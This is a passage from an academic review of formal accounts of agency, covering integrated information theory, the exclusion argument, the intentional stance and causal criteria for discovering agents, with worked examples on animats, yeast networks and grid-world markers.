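The researchers varied the strength of this extra connection. When it was strong, the sensor and motor together had the highest Φ, but they were almost blind to the environment. When it was weak, the highest Φ belonged to all three units, so no separate agent stood out. At a strength of about 1.1, the most integrated system was sometimes the pair and sometimes the whole. Aguilera and colleagues interpret these shifts as an agent opening and closing its connection with its environment. If ΔΦ is the Φ of the pair minus the Φ of the whole, their measure of agency is

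A = ⟨|ΔΦ|⟩ − |⟨ΔΦ⟩|

where the angle brackets denote an average over time. If ΔΦ is always 0.1, both terms are 0.1 and A is zero. If it is 0.1 half the time and −0.1 the other half, the first term is still 0.1 but the second is zero, so A is 0.1.

They then used a genetic algorithm, which selects and varies the best performers over many generations, to evolve agents that had to stay in whichever of two squares was lit. The light switched sides at random, once every 32 steps on average. Strong connections with the environment made the task easy, because an agent could succeed just by reacting. When the task was harder, the successful agents were close to the transition at which the boundary shifts back and forth.

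This is an advance in precision, but the measure leaves out normativity. A can be greater than zero in the first model even though that model has no needs and nothing to maintain. In the second, the researchers chose the goal of staying in the light. Neither model contains an agent under the 2009 definition, however clearly its causal boundary moves.

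## Agents as causal wholes not reducible to their parts

The measure that Aguilera and his co-authors adapted comes from integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed to explain consciousness. Albantakis, Massari and colleagues (2020) apply the theory to agency in *A macro agent and its actions*. They point out that an agent needs a border, but scientists usually take a system's border for granted. The laws of motion don't determine one, because they apply to the front half of a cat and the rug under it just as well as to the whole cat. Albantakis and colleagues want the border to follow from causal relations among the elements, so they look for a set of elements that constrains itself more as a whole than its parts do separately.

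### What a cut destroys

Suppose two lamps swap states at every step. If lamp A is on and lamp B is off now, then A will be off and B on at the next step, and the same was true at the previous step. The present state of the pair therefore specifies two bits about its future and two about its past.

Now cut the connection from A to B and let a coin toss decide what B receives. A will still be off next, because it copies B, but B could be either. The present state now specifies only one bit about the future. It also specifies only one bit about the past, because B's state no longer depends on what A was doing. Cutting the connection from B to A does the same damage. Other wirings give different results:

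| Wiring | Bits specified about the next state | Bits left after the least harmful cut | Is the pair a whole? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each lamp copies the other | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Each lamp keeps its own state | 2 | 2 | No |
| B copies A, and something outside sets A | 1 | 1 | No |

Separating lamps that each keep their own state loses nothing, even though they specify as much about the future as lamps that copy each other. When lamp B copies lamp A but doesn't affect it, a cut in the direction from B to A also changes nothing. In the theory, a system's integrated information is what it loses under its least harmful cut, so any system whose connections all run one way has none.

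Counting bits simplifies the real calculation, which considers every subset of the elements. A subset counts as a mechanism if its present state narrows down both the past and the future of the system in a way that its parts, taken separately, do not. The mechanisms, together with what each one specifies, make up the system's cause-effect structure, C. Integrated information is then

Φ = min D(C, C′)

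where C′ is the structure that remains after a cut, D is a distance between the two structures, and the minimum is over all possible cuts. The probabilities come from imagined interventions that put the system into every possible state, including states it would never reach by itself. A causal border lies where Φ has a peak, so that adding or removing elements would lower it.

Albantakis and colleagues give an example with three elements, in which A and C are on and B is off. Because A is on, B is certain to be on next, and because B is off, C has a 75% chance of being on next. A and C together determine the next state of all three elements. Five of the seven possible subsets are mechanisms. The pair A and B makes a joint difference to the future, but it is not a mechanism because it specifies nothing about the past beyond what A and B specify separately.

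### Two brains that play the same game

*A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) compares simulated creatures, called animats, that behave equally well but have different wiring. An animat has to catch blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3 as they fall towards it one at a time, drifting left or right. Its brain has at most two sensors, two motors and four hidden elements, each of which is on or off. The brains started without connections, and a genetic algorithm selected and varied them for 60,000 generations in 50 separate populations.

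Thirteen populations produced animats that never made a mistake. Six of these had brains with feedback connections, while in the other seven, signals ran only from the sensors towards the motors. The one-way brains have a Φ of zero. Albantakis describes such a brain as a cascade of switches and says any border drawn around it would be arbitrary. A brain whose hidden elements constrain each other contains a small causal whole. In her view, only this second kind is an autonomous entity, although animats of both kinds play equally well.

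She raises a related objection to identifying agents by the information they hold about their surroundings. Researchers can measure how much an animat's internal states reveal about the falling block beyond what its sensors show. A camera scores zero on this measure because it only copies its input. But a researcher has to decide which features of the block to look for, and a correlation between brain and block doesn't show that the brain uses the information. This objection counts against treating any such correlation as a model, but it is weaker against Barzegar and colleagues' definition, which also requires the model to affect later interaction.

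Making agency depend on wiring that makes no difference to behaviour may seem odd. Albantakis accepts that a one-way network could in principle perform any task, given enough elements and time, but argues that networks with feedback use limited resources more efficiently. In a harder game that required more memory, the same type of animat evolved more integrated brains. This explains why evolution might favour integrated systems, but not why an unintegrated system that did the same things would not be an agent.

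### A whole in a model of yeast

In *How causal analysis can reveal autonomy in models of biological systems*, Marshall, Kim and colleagues (2017) applied the analysis to an existing model of cell division in fission yeast. The model contains nine proteins, each present or absent. At each step, a protein appears if its activating signals sufficiently outweigh its inhibiting ones, disappears if they fall short, and stays as it is if they balance. Starting from the right state, the model passes through a sequence that matches the phases of cell division. Of its 512 possible states, 378 lead to the normal final state.

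One protein sends signals but receives none, so Marshall and colleagues excluded it from the candidate wholes. In the final state, the other eight together had a Φ of 0.431, higher than any smaller group. They also formed a whole in all eight states of the normal sequence for which Φ could be calculated. Earlier research had identified a "backbone", a smaller set of connections that produces the same sequence. The backbone has a Φ of zero, and its largest integrated part forms a local peak in only three of the eight states.

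Marshall and colleagues conclude that a system can perform a biological function without being an integrated whole. Their comparison isolates integration less well than the one between the animats, because the connections missing from the backbone also make the network more robust. The two networks go through the same sequence when undisturbed, but may not recover equally well from a disturbance. Integration might therefore matter to a cell in ways that can't be seen in the normal sequence.

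The network is also only a small part of a yeast cell. Marshall and colleagues leave open whether the membrane of a complete cell would fall within its causal border or be a helpful background condition. On Moreno and Mossio's account of self-maintenance, the membrane belongs to the cell because the cell produces it and depends on it. A sufficiently detailed model could therefore show that the same organism has different boundaries under the two accounts. Researchers can't yet build and analyse such a model, partly because each additional on/off element doubles the number of states.

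### An agent at a larger scale than its gates

The border also depends on the scale of description. Albantakis and colleagues took an animat that had evolved to catch blocks of sizes 3 and 6 and avoid those of sizes 4 and 5, which it did with 97.7% accuracy. Its brain had two sensors, two motors and three hidden elements (A, B and C). They then replaced each hidden element and each motor with a "black box" of 10 to 17 simple logic gates, which made 72 micro elements in all. Each box takes four small time steps to do what the original element did in one. The large-scale description includes only the state of each box's output gate at every fourth step.

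The 43 gates that make up A, B and C have a Φ of 0.032. The same system has a higher Φ when described as three black boxes. The researchers test the same cuts between gates at both scales; otherwise, a large-scale description could raise Φ simply by hiding weak connections inside the boxes. The least harmful cut separates two gates in box B. Over one small step, it affects only what those two gates specify. Over four steps, the disturbance has time to reach the box's output and also changes how A and C constrain B. Albantakis and colleagues conclude that the three boxes are more autonomous than the gates that compose them.

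The researchers built the boxes to reproduce an evolved brain, so the example shows that Φ can be higher at a larger scale, but not that this is true in animals. The sensors and motors also fall outside the causal border, because no connections run from the brain back to the sensors or from the motors back to the brain. Strictly speaking, the agent therefore consists of only the three hidden elements, and the sensors and motors are part of its environment.

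### Does the account require consciousness?

In this paper, Albantakis and colleagues don't require an agent to be conscious, though Barzegar and colleagues cite it as an example of a strong account of agency, on which an agent must have some minimal grade of consciousness. In a footnote, Albantakis and colleagues explain that they are interested in autonomy and causal borders, for which they use a local peak of Φ. According to integrated information theory, a conscious system must have a global peak, meaning a higher Φ than any overlapping set of elements at any scale. They couldn't check this for the animat and allow that a smaller group of gates or an intermediate scale might have a higher Φ.

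The yeast model shows that a group can meet one of the two conditions without meeting the other. Three of its proteins form a local peak with a Φ of 0.090, but they lie within the group of eight, whose Φ is 0.431. Under the theory, the three proteins have a causal border but cannot be conscious, because each element can belong to only one conscious whole.

The criticism still has some basis. If an agent's Φ turned out to be a global peak, anyone who accepted the whole theory would have to call the agent conscious, even if it consisted of a few logic gates. But someone can use Φ to measure causal unity without accepting the theory of consciousness for which Tononi developed it. The definition of an agent's border is naturalised because it relies only on causal relations and uses no mental terms.

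The more serious omission is normativity. Φ might be used to find where an agent ends, but it doesn't determine what would count as failure for that agent. Albantakis chose what the animats had to catch, and she says their apparent intentions come from us rather than from them. She expects that a system would need an enormous number of mechanisms to have goals of its own, and leaves open which kind of causal structure would produce such goals.

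### The exclusion argument

If an agent is a whole with causal constraints of its own, it should make a difference that its particles do not already make. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that nothing above the basic physical level can do this. Suppose someone wants a drink and reaches for a glass of water. His exclusion argument then runs as follows:

1. *Supervenience.* The wish cannot change unless something in the person's microphysical state changes.
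2. *Completeness.* The movement of the arm has a sufficient microphysical cause, such as the earlier state of the particles in the brain and body.
3. *Distinctness.* The wish is not identical to that microphysical state. The same wish could exist with the particles arranged slightly differently.
4. *Exclusion.* An event does not have two distinct sufficient causes, except in unusual cases such as two bullets striking a victim at the same moment.
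5. The wish therefore does not cause the movement.

According to Barandiaran, anyone who thinks the whole adds causal powers of its own must say either that microphysical explanations are incomplete or that events have more causes than they need.

If the argument works for agents, it also works for a heart pumping blood and a hammer driving a nail, since hearts and hammers also supervene on particles. Some philosophers conclude that a premise must be wrong, while others accept that hearts and hammers cause things only in a derivative sense. Experiments bear most directly on completeness, which would be false if particles in a living brain moved differently from what the laws of physics predict. None of the replies below predicts such a deviation, so they have to answer the argument in other ways.

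### Causes at the scale where they are strongest

In 2013 the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, with Albantakis and Tononi, argued that a large-scale description can contain stronger causal relations than the small-scale description on which it supervenes, which is known as causal emergence. They measure causal strength by how much we learn about what happens next if we put a system into each of its possible states equally often.

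For example, suppose a house has three connected rooms and a closed cupboard. A mouse in any room is equally likely to be in any of the three at the next step, while a mouse in the cupboard stays there. If we place the mouse in each of the four locations equally often, its next location has two bits of uncertainty. Knowing where we placed it reduces this to an average of ¾ log₂ 3, or about 1.19 bits, so the causal relation has a strength of about 0.81 bits. If we instead describe the mouse only as "loose" or "shut in" and choose each state half the time, its present state determines its next one, and the strength is one bit. The coarser description has the stronger causal relation because it ignores random movement between rooms.

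This result depends on how often we shut the mouse in the cupboard, which is a quarter of the time in the first test and half the time in the second. If we did so a quarter of the time in both tests, both descriptions would give 0.81 bits. The whole gain in this example therefore comes from changing the interventions, and someone who accepts the exclusion argument can say that nothing about the mouse has changed.

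Albantakis and colleagues' logic gates behave deterministically, so their case for large-scale causes can't rely on averaging out noise. It relies on the causes of a particular action. Suppose the animat moves left, which requires the left motor to be on and the right motor to be off. An AND gate, which is on only if both its inputs are on, controls each motor:

- The left gate is on, so both its inputs must have been on. That singles out one of four equally likely possibilities, which gives two bits.
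- The right gate is off because one particular input was off. For an AND gate that is off, the probability of this is ⅔ instead of ½, which gives log₂ (4/3), or about 0.415 bits.

The two gates share no inputs, so at the level of gates their combined state has no cause beyond the causes of each gate's state. At the level of black boxes, the earlier state of one sensor and two of the hidden elements, A and C, causes the combination of motor states, with a strength of 0.35 bits beyond the causes of each motor's state. Albantakis and colleagues accept that someone could predict the move from the gates alone. But they distinguish predicting an event from explaining what caused it, and say that only the large-scale description explains why the animat moved left. They therefore reject the completeness premise if it means that the state of the gates is the full cause of everything the animat does.

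The comparison is slightly uneven because it looks back one small step at the level of gates but four at the level of boxes. Since the state of a box is the state of its output gate, the supposed large-scale cause consists of the states of a sensor and two particular gates four steps earlier. A reductionist can accept that cause and call it microphysical. The researchers' own results support this reading. When they traced the causes of the move back through 31 small steps, the output gates of A, B and C contributed most at every fourth step. This shows that some gates matter much more than others, and that a good description should concentrate on them.

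*When is an action caused from within?* (2019), by Juel and three co-authors, uses the same tracing method to measure how far animats' actions come from inside them. The animats have different sensors and face tasks of varying difficulty. Such a measure could distinguish an animal's own movements from those caused by the wind. It would not obviously help with Davidson's climber, because his slip and a deliberate release can both be traced back to his wish to be rid of the other man.

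Marshall and colleagues suggest an experiment in real cells that disables the genes for the three yeast proteins that form a local peak of Φ. The proteins should have a joint effect, so disabling all three genes should disrupt cell division by more than the sum of the disruptions from disabling each gene alone. That result would support their analysis of the network, but it wouldn't refute the exclusion argument, since a reductionist also expects genes to interact.

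### Laws for the agent

Ohmura and colleagues think that measures such as Hoel's cannot show that a higher level causes anything. An electroencephalogram, for example, coarsely summarizes brain activity, and nobody can change the summary without changing the activity. By their formal definition, if the lower level follows its own law, xₜ₊₁ = p(xₜ), and the higher-level state is a function of the lower-level state, Xₜ = b(xₜ), then X is an epiphenomenon, meaning that it accompanies what happens without causing any of it. Better predictions from X would not change this.

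To avoid this result, they add a second law. The higher level in their model contains several functions that depend on physical quantities, such as the strengths of connections between neurons. It also contains a list of symbols that determines how to combine the functions into an equation. A feedback mechanism adjusts the physical quantities until the equation holds. The list follows its own law, and changing it changes what the lower level tends towards.

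Suppose that function X doubles a number and function Y adds an adjustable quantity y to it. If the list specifies the equation XY = YX, applying the functions in either order should give the same result. Starting from 1, one order gives 2 + 2y and the other gives 2 + y, so feedback brings y to 0. If the equation in the list is then changed to XX = Y, doubling twice should give the same result as adding y. Starting from 1, this requires 4 = 1 + y, so feedback brings y to 3. The change in the equation comes before the physical change, as we would expect if it were the cause.

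Ohmura and colleagues identify the law that changes the list with the "I" that initiates an act. They argue that Kim confused two senses of the completeness premise. They accept that physical events have only physical causes, but reject the claim that each level is closed, with events at the lower level depending only on that level's own laws.

The model probably doesn't escape the exclusion argument. A heating timer changes the target temperature at set hours, whatever the temperature of the room, and the boiler then brings the room to the new target. The room's temperature doesn't determine the timer's settings, but the timer's circuit does. Likewise, the list must be stored in something physical to affect a brain. If we include that storage in the lower level, a single law governs the whole, and the higher level is again an epiphenomenon by Ohmura and colleagues' own definition. They regard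 such hardware details as inessential to agency, but the exclusion argument concerns the complete physical state, including the hardware.

The model may still be useful as a theory of how people change their goals. Neuroscientists could look for discrete brain states that reset the targets of feedback control and that change independently of the activity they control. Finding them would support the model's two-part design but would not show that anything in the brain lacks a microphysical cause.

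### Selection by the whole

Barandiaran defends the causal role of wholes with a simpler case. If we shake flour in a sieve, small particles fall through and large ones stay behind. We can predict the result from the size of the holes without tracking individual particles, and he concludes that the structure of the sieve is the main cause of the separation. When we heat a shallow layer of liquid from below, the liquid can form a pattern of circulation called a convection cell. This pattern guides the molecules much as the sieve sorts the flour, but it is not a separate object, because the movement of the molecules sustains it. Barandiaran thinks that an organism similarly selects among small fluctuations in its body and channels some of them into action.

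He contrasts this with simply pushing a body. A whispered word carries about 10⁻⁹ joules and can send millions of people to another country, whereas he estimates that moving them by external force would take between 10⁹ and 10¹⁵ joules. The energy for the journey therefore doesn't come from the whisper. Releasing stored energy with a small trigger isn't enough for agency, since a spark can set off a warehouse full of explosives. The difference has to lie in how an organism directs its stored energy, which the comparison with the sieve is meant to explain.

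Barandiaran holds that the whole organisation is no different from its constituents together with all their relations, but he denies that it reduces to the properties of individual parts or to an average over them. This amounts to rejecting the distinctness premise. If the organisation is the particles in their relations, the two can't be competing causes of the same movement, and the exclusion argument doesn't apply.

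The reply is sound, but it gives the agent no causal power beyond that of its suitably arranged particles. Barandiaran sometimes claims more, saying that an agent's goals can't be deduced from general physical and chemical laws. That is true, but we also can't deduce the position of Mars from the law of gravity without knowing where Mars was before. The exclusion argument starts from the complete physical state as well as the laws, so his point doesn't answer it.

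Researchers can test the more modest claim by varying the small-scale details of a convection cell or a bacterium. If the same pattern of behaviour returns, the organisation explains the behaviour better than a list of molecular positions does. If small changes in those positions regularly alter the outcome, the organisation explains less than Barandiaran thinks.

### Either large-scale variables or microphysics

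Rovelli accepts that values, rules, memories and calculations can explain choices, but argues that there are then only two possibilities. If these high-level facts are enough to determine what someone does, they are ordinary large-scale variables, like the temperature and pressure of a gas. A chess program's choice of move is determined this way, and nobody thinks that the computer's electrons disobey physics. If the high-level facts aren't enough, only the microphysics can settle the choice, and histories branch, as they do for the man at the door.

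Neither possibility requires a gap in the laws of physics, so Rovelli need not reject completeness or supervenience. He also treats high-level explanations as valid, which implies that he rejects the exclusion premise for causes at different levels of description. The program's rules and the electrons in its circuits both explain the move. Repeated trials could distinguish his two cases. If people with the same values, memories and information always chose alike, the large-scale variables would be sufficient. In practice, nobody can measure all three well enough to be sure they match.

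Many choices probably fall between the two cases. A person's preferences may exclude seven of the ten dishes on a menu, or make one dish much more likely than the others without making it certain. Microphysics would then determine the rest, but attributing the choice to microphysics alone would be misleading. Rovelli's argument still holds, because large-scale variables can determine probabilities without interfering with the particles.

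His view of time suggests a further reply to Kim, although he doesn't make it when he discusses top-down causation. The microscopic laws have no preferred direction in time, so in a deterministic world the earlier state of all the particles fixes the later state, and vice versa. If a cause must come before its effect as well as fix it, the microscopic description contains no causes, and the completeness premise is false as Kim states it. The particles would still determine every movement of the arm, but we would speak of causes only at the level where we also speak of wishes and glasses of water.

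## Agency as a way of describing a system

We talk about people's beliefs and desires because doing so helps us predict what they will do. If a friend is thirsty and believes there is juice in the fridge, you can guess that she will go to the fridge without knowing anything about her neurons. Dennett turned this habit into an account of agency. We take what he calls the intentional stance towards a system when we treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predict that it will do what such an agent would do. We take the physical stance when we predict its behaviour from its physical make-up and the laws of physics, and the design stance when we predict its behaviour from its intended function. On this account, a system is an agent if we can predict its behaviour well by taking the intentional stance.

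*Agents and Devices* discusses some of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws directly give us the parabolic path of a falling stone, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves the shape of the path unexplained. By contrast, a mechanical description of a neural network that plays Go is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but it takes only a few words to say that the network is trying to win. Such a network can play well just by reacting to the position on the board, so the intentional stance can suit a system that reacts without planning.

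### Why agency isn't just a convention

Even if the stance is optional, describing a system as an agent is not just a convention, because conventions have alternatives that would work equally well. A country where everyone drives on the left, for example, could have chosen the right. Suppose a cat's food is behind a closed door and a window is open. Someone who assumes that the cat wants the food will predict that it goes through the window or, if the window is shut, tries the cat flap. Someone who assumes that the cat wants to avoid the food will keep making wrong predictions, even if every observer shares that assumption.

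A physicist who could track every particle in a cat could predict its path to food. But she would need a new calculation for each arrangement of particles, and the calculations would not reveal that in every case the cat gets to its food by whatever route is open. Dennett holds that such patterns are real features of the cat's behaviour, even though we notice them only if we choose to take the intentional stance, which means treating the cat as having beliefs and desires.

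### Agent or device?

In *Agents and Devices*, Laurent Orseau and his co-authors turn the choice between stances into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that links its inputs to its outputs. They describe an agent by a goal, and assume that it usually does whatever serves the goal best. An observer who initially considers both descriptions equally likely can then apply Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

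G is the probability that an agent would produce the observed behaviour, averaged over all the goals the observer considers. D is the corresponding average over devices.

For example, suppose a marker on a grid can move up, down, left or right. It moves right eight times along an empty corridor, with a blue balloon far ahead and three other balloons behind. We can use the paper's formulas to calculate the probability that the marker is an agent, as follows.

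1. An agent that wants the blue balloon makes the best move with probability 1 − ε. The observer doesn't know ε and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Averaged over those values, the probability of eight best moves in a row is 1/9. Blue is one of four equally likely goals, and the other three contribute almost nothing, so G is about 1/36, or 0.028.
2. A device has a fixed but unknown probability of making each move in a given situation. The observer expects "right" with probability 1/4 at first, then 2/5, then 3/6, and so on up to 8/11, as the habit becomes clear. Multiplying these together gives D = 1/165, or 0.006.
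3. The probability that the marker is an agent is therefore 0.028/(0.028 + 0.006), or 82%.

A sliding puck would make the same moves, and hardly anyone would call it an agent. The device description predicts the moves poorly because the observer has to learn from scratch that the marker keeps going. If we give half the weight among devices to the rule "carry on in the same direction", D rises to about 0.5 and the probability of an agent falls to 5%. The answer therefore depends on which mechanical explanations the observer already has. Orseau and his co-authors accept this and call their definition relative.

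They tested the method on paths that they chose themselves, with these results:

| Path of the marker | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Less than one in 100 million |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 0.999 |
| Takes 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 0.99999 |
| Heads for one balloon, then switches to another | Almost 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 0.08 |

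The marker that switched balloons counted as an agent only because the observer allowed agents to change goals. When each agent had one fixed goal, the device description fitted better. The method also classified a marker that turned whenever it met a wall as a device, although people might say that it wanted to avoid walls. The result for random movement is less informative than it looks, because the formula only compares the two descriptions with each other and neither explains the path. The researchers did not check whether people would classify the paths the same way.

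In the general version of the method, an observer considers every rule that a computer could follow and gives each a weight of 2⁻ˡ, where l is the length of its description in bits. This creates a problem, because one of those rules can include a planner that works out the best moves for any goal. The observer can therefore redescribe any agent as a device by adding a fixed number of bits, and the advantage of the agent description can never exceed that number, however long the observer watches. Orseau and his co-authors suggest also penalising rules that take a long time to compute. But the time the agent description spends on planning isn't penalised, so everything may now look like an agent. To offset this, they propose doubling the penalty for the length of a goal, but they give no independent reason for choosing that penalty.

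### From physical states to beliefs

The comparison between agents and devices uses only a system's behaviour. In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) ask when we can consistently treat a system's internal states as beliefs. They start with a machine that has a set of physical states and a rule for how each input changes its state. To interpret the machine, we need a set of hypotheses about the outside world, a model and a map. The model φ(s | h) gives the probability of input s if hypothesis h is true. The map ψ(h | y) gives the degree of belief in h that we attribute to the machine when it is in physical state y.

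The map has to satisfy a consistency condition. Whenever input s can take the machine from state y to state y′,

ψ(h | y′) = ψ(h | y) φ(s | h) / Σ ψ(h′ | y) φ(s | h′)

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses h′. This is Bayes' rule. It requires the belief we attribute to the new state to be the one that an ideal reasoner would reach from the old belief after receiving s. (This version assumes that the true hypothesis never changes. Virgo and colleagues also give a version for a changing world.)

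One of their examples is a counter that goes up by 1 for one kind of input and down by 1 for another. Suppose the inputs are heads and tails from a coin that lands heads either 75% or 25% of the time. If the counter is at k, we can take its belief that the coin favours heads to be 3ᵏ/(1 + 3ᵏ). At 0 the belief is 0.5, after one head it is 0.75, and after two it is 0.9. Bayes' rule gives the same figures, so the interpretation is consistent.

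That interpretation isn't the only consistent one. If the coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, a belief of 9ᵏ/(1 + 9ᵏ) is also consistent, and the same reading of 1 now means a belief of 0.9. Virgo and colleagues accept that a machine's dynamics can't identify the correct interpretation, but they leave open whether its designer's intentions or its evolution might.

But we can't interpret a machine however we like. If a finite machine can go from any state to any other on any input, we can only attribute the same beliefs to all its states. This condition may be too strict for real cells, because thermal noise makes many improbable transitions possible. Virgo and colleagues expect similar conditions to exist for approximate reasoning. The condition is also too lenient in one way, because it doesn't constrain what happens after an input that is impossible under the model. Someone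 could therefore defend a poor interpretation by treating the inputs that don't fit it as impossible.

The condition doesn't involve the machine's actual surroundings, so the machine can have false beliefs. Someone could connect the counter to a fair coin, and after two heads the counter would still be 90% confident that the coin favoured heads. Barzegar and colleagues' account of modelling had trouble allowing for errors like this.

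A machine that only updates beliefs is not yet an agent. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) adds actions and goals by using POMDPs, which are a standard type of decision problem in which the agent can't observe the whole state of the world. Given a machine and a POMDP, we can in principle check whether the machine's states encode beliefs about what it can't observe and whether its actions are the best ones given those beliefs. The test is whether the agent interpretation is consistent with the physical dynamics, rather than Dennett's test of which stance predicts better.

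### A goal for everything

Requiring only that a system's behaviour be consistent with the beliefs and goal we attribute to it does not exclude any system. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) represents a system's beliefs and goal together as an imagined environment in which the system may or may not succeed. We may attribute these beliefs and this goal to the system if its behaviour gives it the best possible chance of succeeding at least once in that environment. Every system meets this condition for some environment. For example, a rock meets it for an environment in which success is certain whatever the system does, because no other behaviour could do better.

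They also show that we can pick out a system uniquely by such a description only if its behaviour is deterministic. If a system chooses at random between two actions and does as well as possible, both actions must be equally good, so a system that always took one of them would do equally well. Limited memory creates exceptions. Suppose a driver has to take the second of two exits but can't remember whether he has passed the first. If he always turns off he leaves too early, and if he never does he misses the exit. His best policy is to toss a coin at each exit, which succeeds a quarter of the time.

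Goals can also affect which beliefs we attribute to a system. For example, a shipwrecked sailor fires flares at night but can't see whether any ship has noticed. She should act as though none has, because if one has, nothing else she does will matter. McGregor and colleagues prove more generally that, after each input, we can use Bayes' rule to update the beliefs we attribute to a system, provided we also assume that it hasn't succeeded yet. These beliefs may therefore be more pessimistic than the evidence warrants. They also show that there is always another description of the system whose beliefs follow the ordinary rule.

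If every system has a goal under some description, the intentional stance seems to make everything an agent. The usual reply is that most of these descriptions are useless, as the marker in the corridor shows. "It is content with anything" makes all four moves equally good at every step, so it gives the eight observed moves a probability of (1/4)⁸, or one in 65,536. "It wants to make exactly these eight moves" predicts them perfectly, but specifying one sequence out of 65,536 takes 16 bits, which reduces the description's weight to 2⁻¹⁶, or one in 65,536. Both do far worse than the device description, which scores one in 165. "It wants the blue balloon" does better, scoring one in 36, because it is short and rules out most of what the marker could have done.

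Appealing to simplicity is a good reply to the claim that everything is an agent, but it isn't always enough to work out what an agent wants. An agent that wants cheese and always chooses well behaves exactly like one that hates cheese and always chooses badly, and the two descriptions are about equally short. The length of a description also depends on the language we use, which makes a big difference if we have seen little of the behaviour.

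Light is a harder case. Light travelling from a point in the air to a point under water takes the quickest route, bending at the surface because it moves more slowly in water. The description "it wants to arrive as soon as possible" is short and predicts the path exactly. The law of refraction is about as short, so describing the light as having a goal gains us nothing. But the two descriptions being about equally short is a weak reason to deny that a ray of light is an agent.

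### Would it have acted differently?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a criterion that handles the ray of light better. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy, the rule by which it acts, if its actions affected the world differently. Suppose you shine a torch into a pond so that the beam hits a coin on the bottom. If someone moves the coin, the beam still goes to the old spot. Light takes the quickest route between two points only once we have fixed both points. It does bend differently in glass, but only because the glass affects it on the way. The direction of the torch doesn't change to make the beam reach the coin.

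Kenton and colleagues give the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe but wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. They object that the method in *Agents and Devices* considers only what a system does, so it could mistake the rock for an agent. They add that a system with a single yes-or-no choice behaves so simply that mentioning a goal doesn't shorten the description. We can avoid both problems with an experiment, such as moving the balloon to find out whether the marker in the corridor wants it.

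In an example of the method, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but because of ice it ends up where it intended only with probability p. The cheese is on the right with probability q and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

| p | q | Chance of cheese if it chooses left | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Best choice |
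|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Right |

The experimenters change p or q, let the mouse learn about the change over many trials, and see whether its policy changes. They can also find out what the mouse wants by making its chance of getting the cheese the same wherever it ends up. The mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, so it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

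Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure correctly identifies all the agents and their goals under certain assumptions, including that agents always choose optimally and that experimenters can change every relevant rule. It can fail when the assumptions don't hold. For example, if a robot helps a person and both have exactly the same goal, the procedure counts them as one agent.

The criterion also makes agency depend on how much of a system's history we include. A program trained by reward and then frozen wouldn't change its policy if its actions began to have different effects, so it isn't an agent by itself. But its training would have produced a different program had those effects been different, so the program and its training together are an agent. Similarly, only those of Ried and colleagues' simulated locusts that are still learning would adapt, so only they are agents by themselves.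 Kenton and colleagues consider it an insight that simple agents owe much of their goal-directedness to whatever created them. The drawback is that if a plumber had picked the rock to fit the pipe, the rock and its selection together would also count as an agent, although the agent is surely the plumber.

The criterion can tell a slip from a deliberate act, provided we change which movement produces the result and not just whether any movement does. Davidson describes a climber whose grip slips because the thought of letting go of the man on his rope unnerves him. If letting go wouldn't have rid him of the man, he wouldn't have had the thought and his hand wouldn't have slipped, so the slip seems to depend on its effects just as a deliberate release would. But if the rope ran through a clamp that opened only when he squeezed it, a climber who meant to drop the other man would squeeze, whereas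 a nervous one would still loosen his grip.

Ohmura and colleagues object to all these approaches, including Kenton and colleagues' work, because predicting behaviour is different from finding the mechanism that causes it. They also think that whether a system counts as an agent may depend on whether the observer takes agency to mean pursuing a goal, switching between goals, generating new ones or determining one's own acts. Their first objection is fair against a comparison of predictions, but it has less force against the mouse experiments, which do reveal a causal dependence, though not what happens in the mouse's brain to produce it. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) adopts the causal criterion, but also requires the system to represent how actions lead to outcomes, and treats agency as a matter of degree.

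### What a frame contains

Even with experiments, the answer depends on which variables we include. If the experimenters leave the cheese out of their causal model of the mouse, the procedure concludes that the mouse wants to be on a particular square. Kenton and colleagues therefore describe a choice of variables as a frame. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend the idea to agency as a whole. They start from Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions, which they divide into four properties, and argue that we can't determine whether a system has any of these without making a further choice. A frame consists of four such choices:

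- a boundary between the system and its surroundings
- a reference object, such as a set of causal variables, for deciding whether the system is the source of its actions
- a principle for deciding whether it is meaningfully pursuing a goal
- a decision about which changes in behaviour count as adaptation

For individuality, Abel and colleagues use Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which we can treat as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. Similarly, we can include all the layers of a neural network in an artificial agent or only the last few, and this can change which policy is best for it. This is the weakest of the four arguments. A person with a stick also weighs more than a person without one, but that doesn't make weight depend on a frame, because we have weighed two different things. Abel and colleagues recognise that individuality may differ from the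 other properties in this way, and they don't base their argument on it.

The next property is being the source of one's actions. A bird flaps its own wings, whereas a wall falls because a wrecking ball hits it. Abel and colleagues rely on Kenton and colleagues' result that different sets of variables can lead to different conclusions about whether a causal model contains an agent. The result is sound, but some sets of variables are better than others. A model of a mouse that leaves out the cheese wrongly predicts what the mouse will do when someone moves the cheese, and adding the missing variable corrects the prediction.

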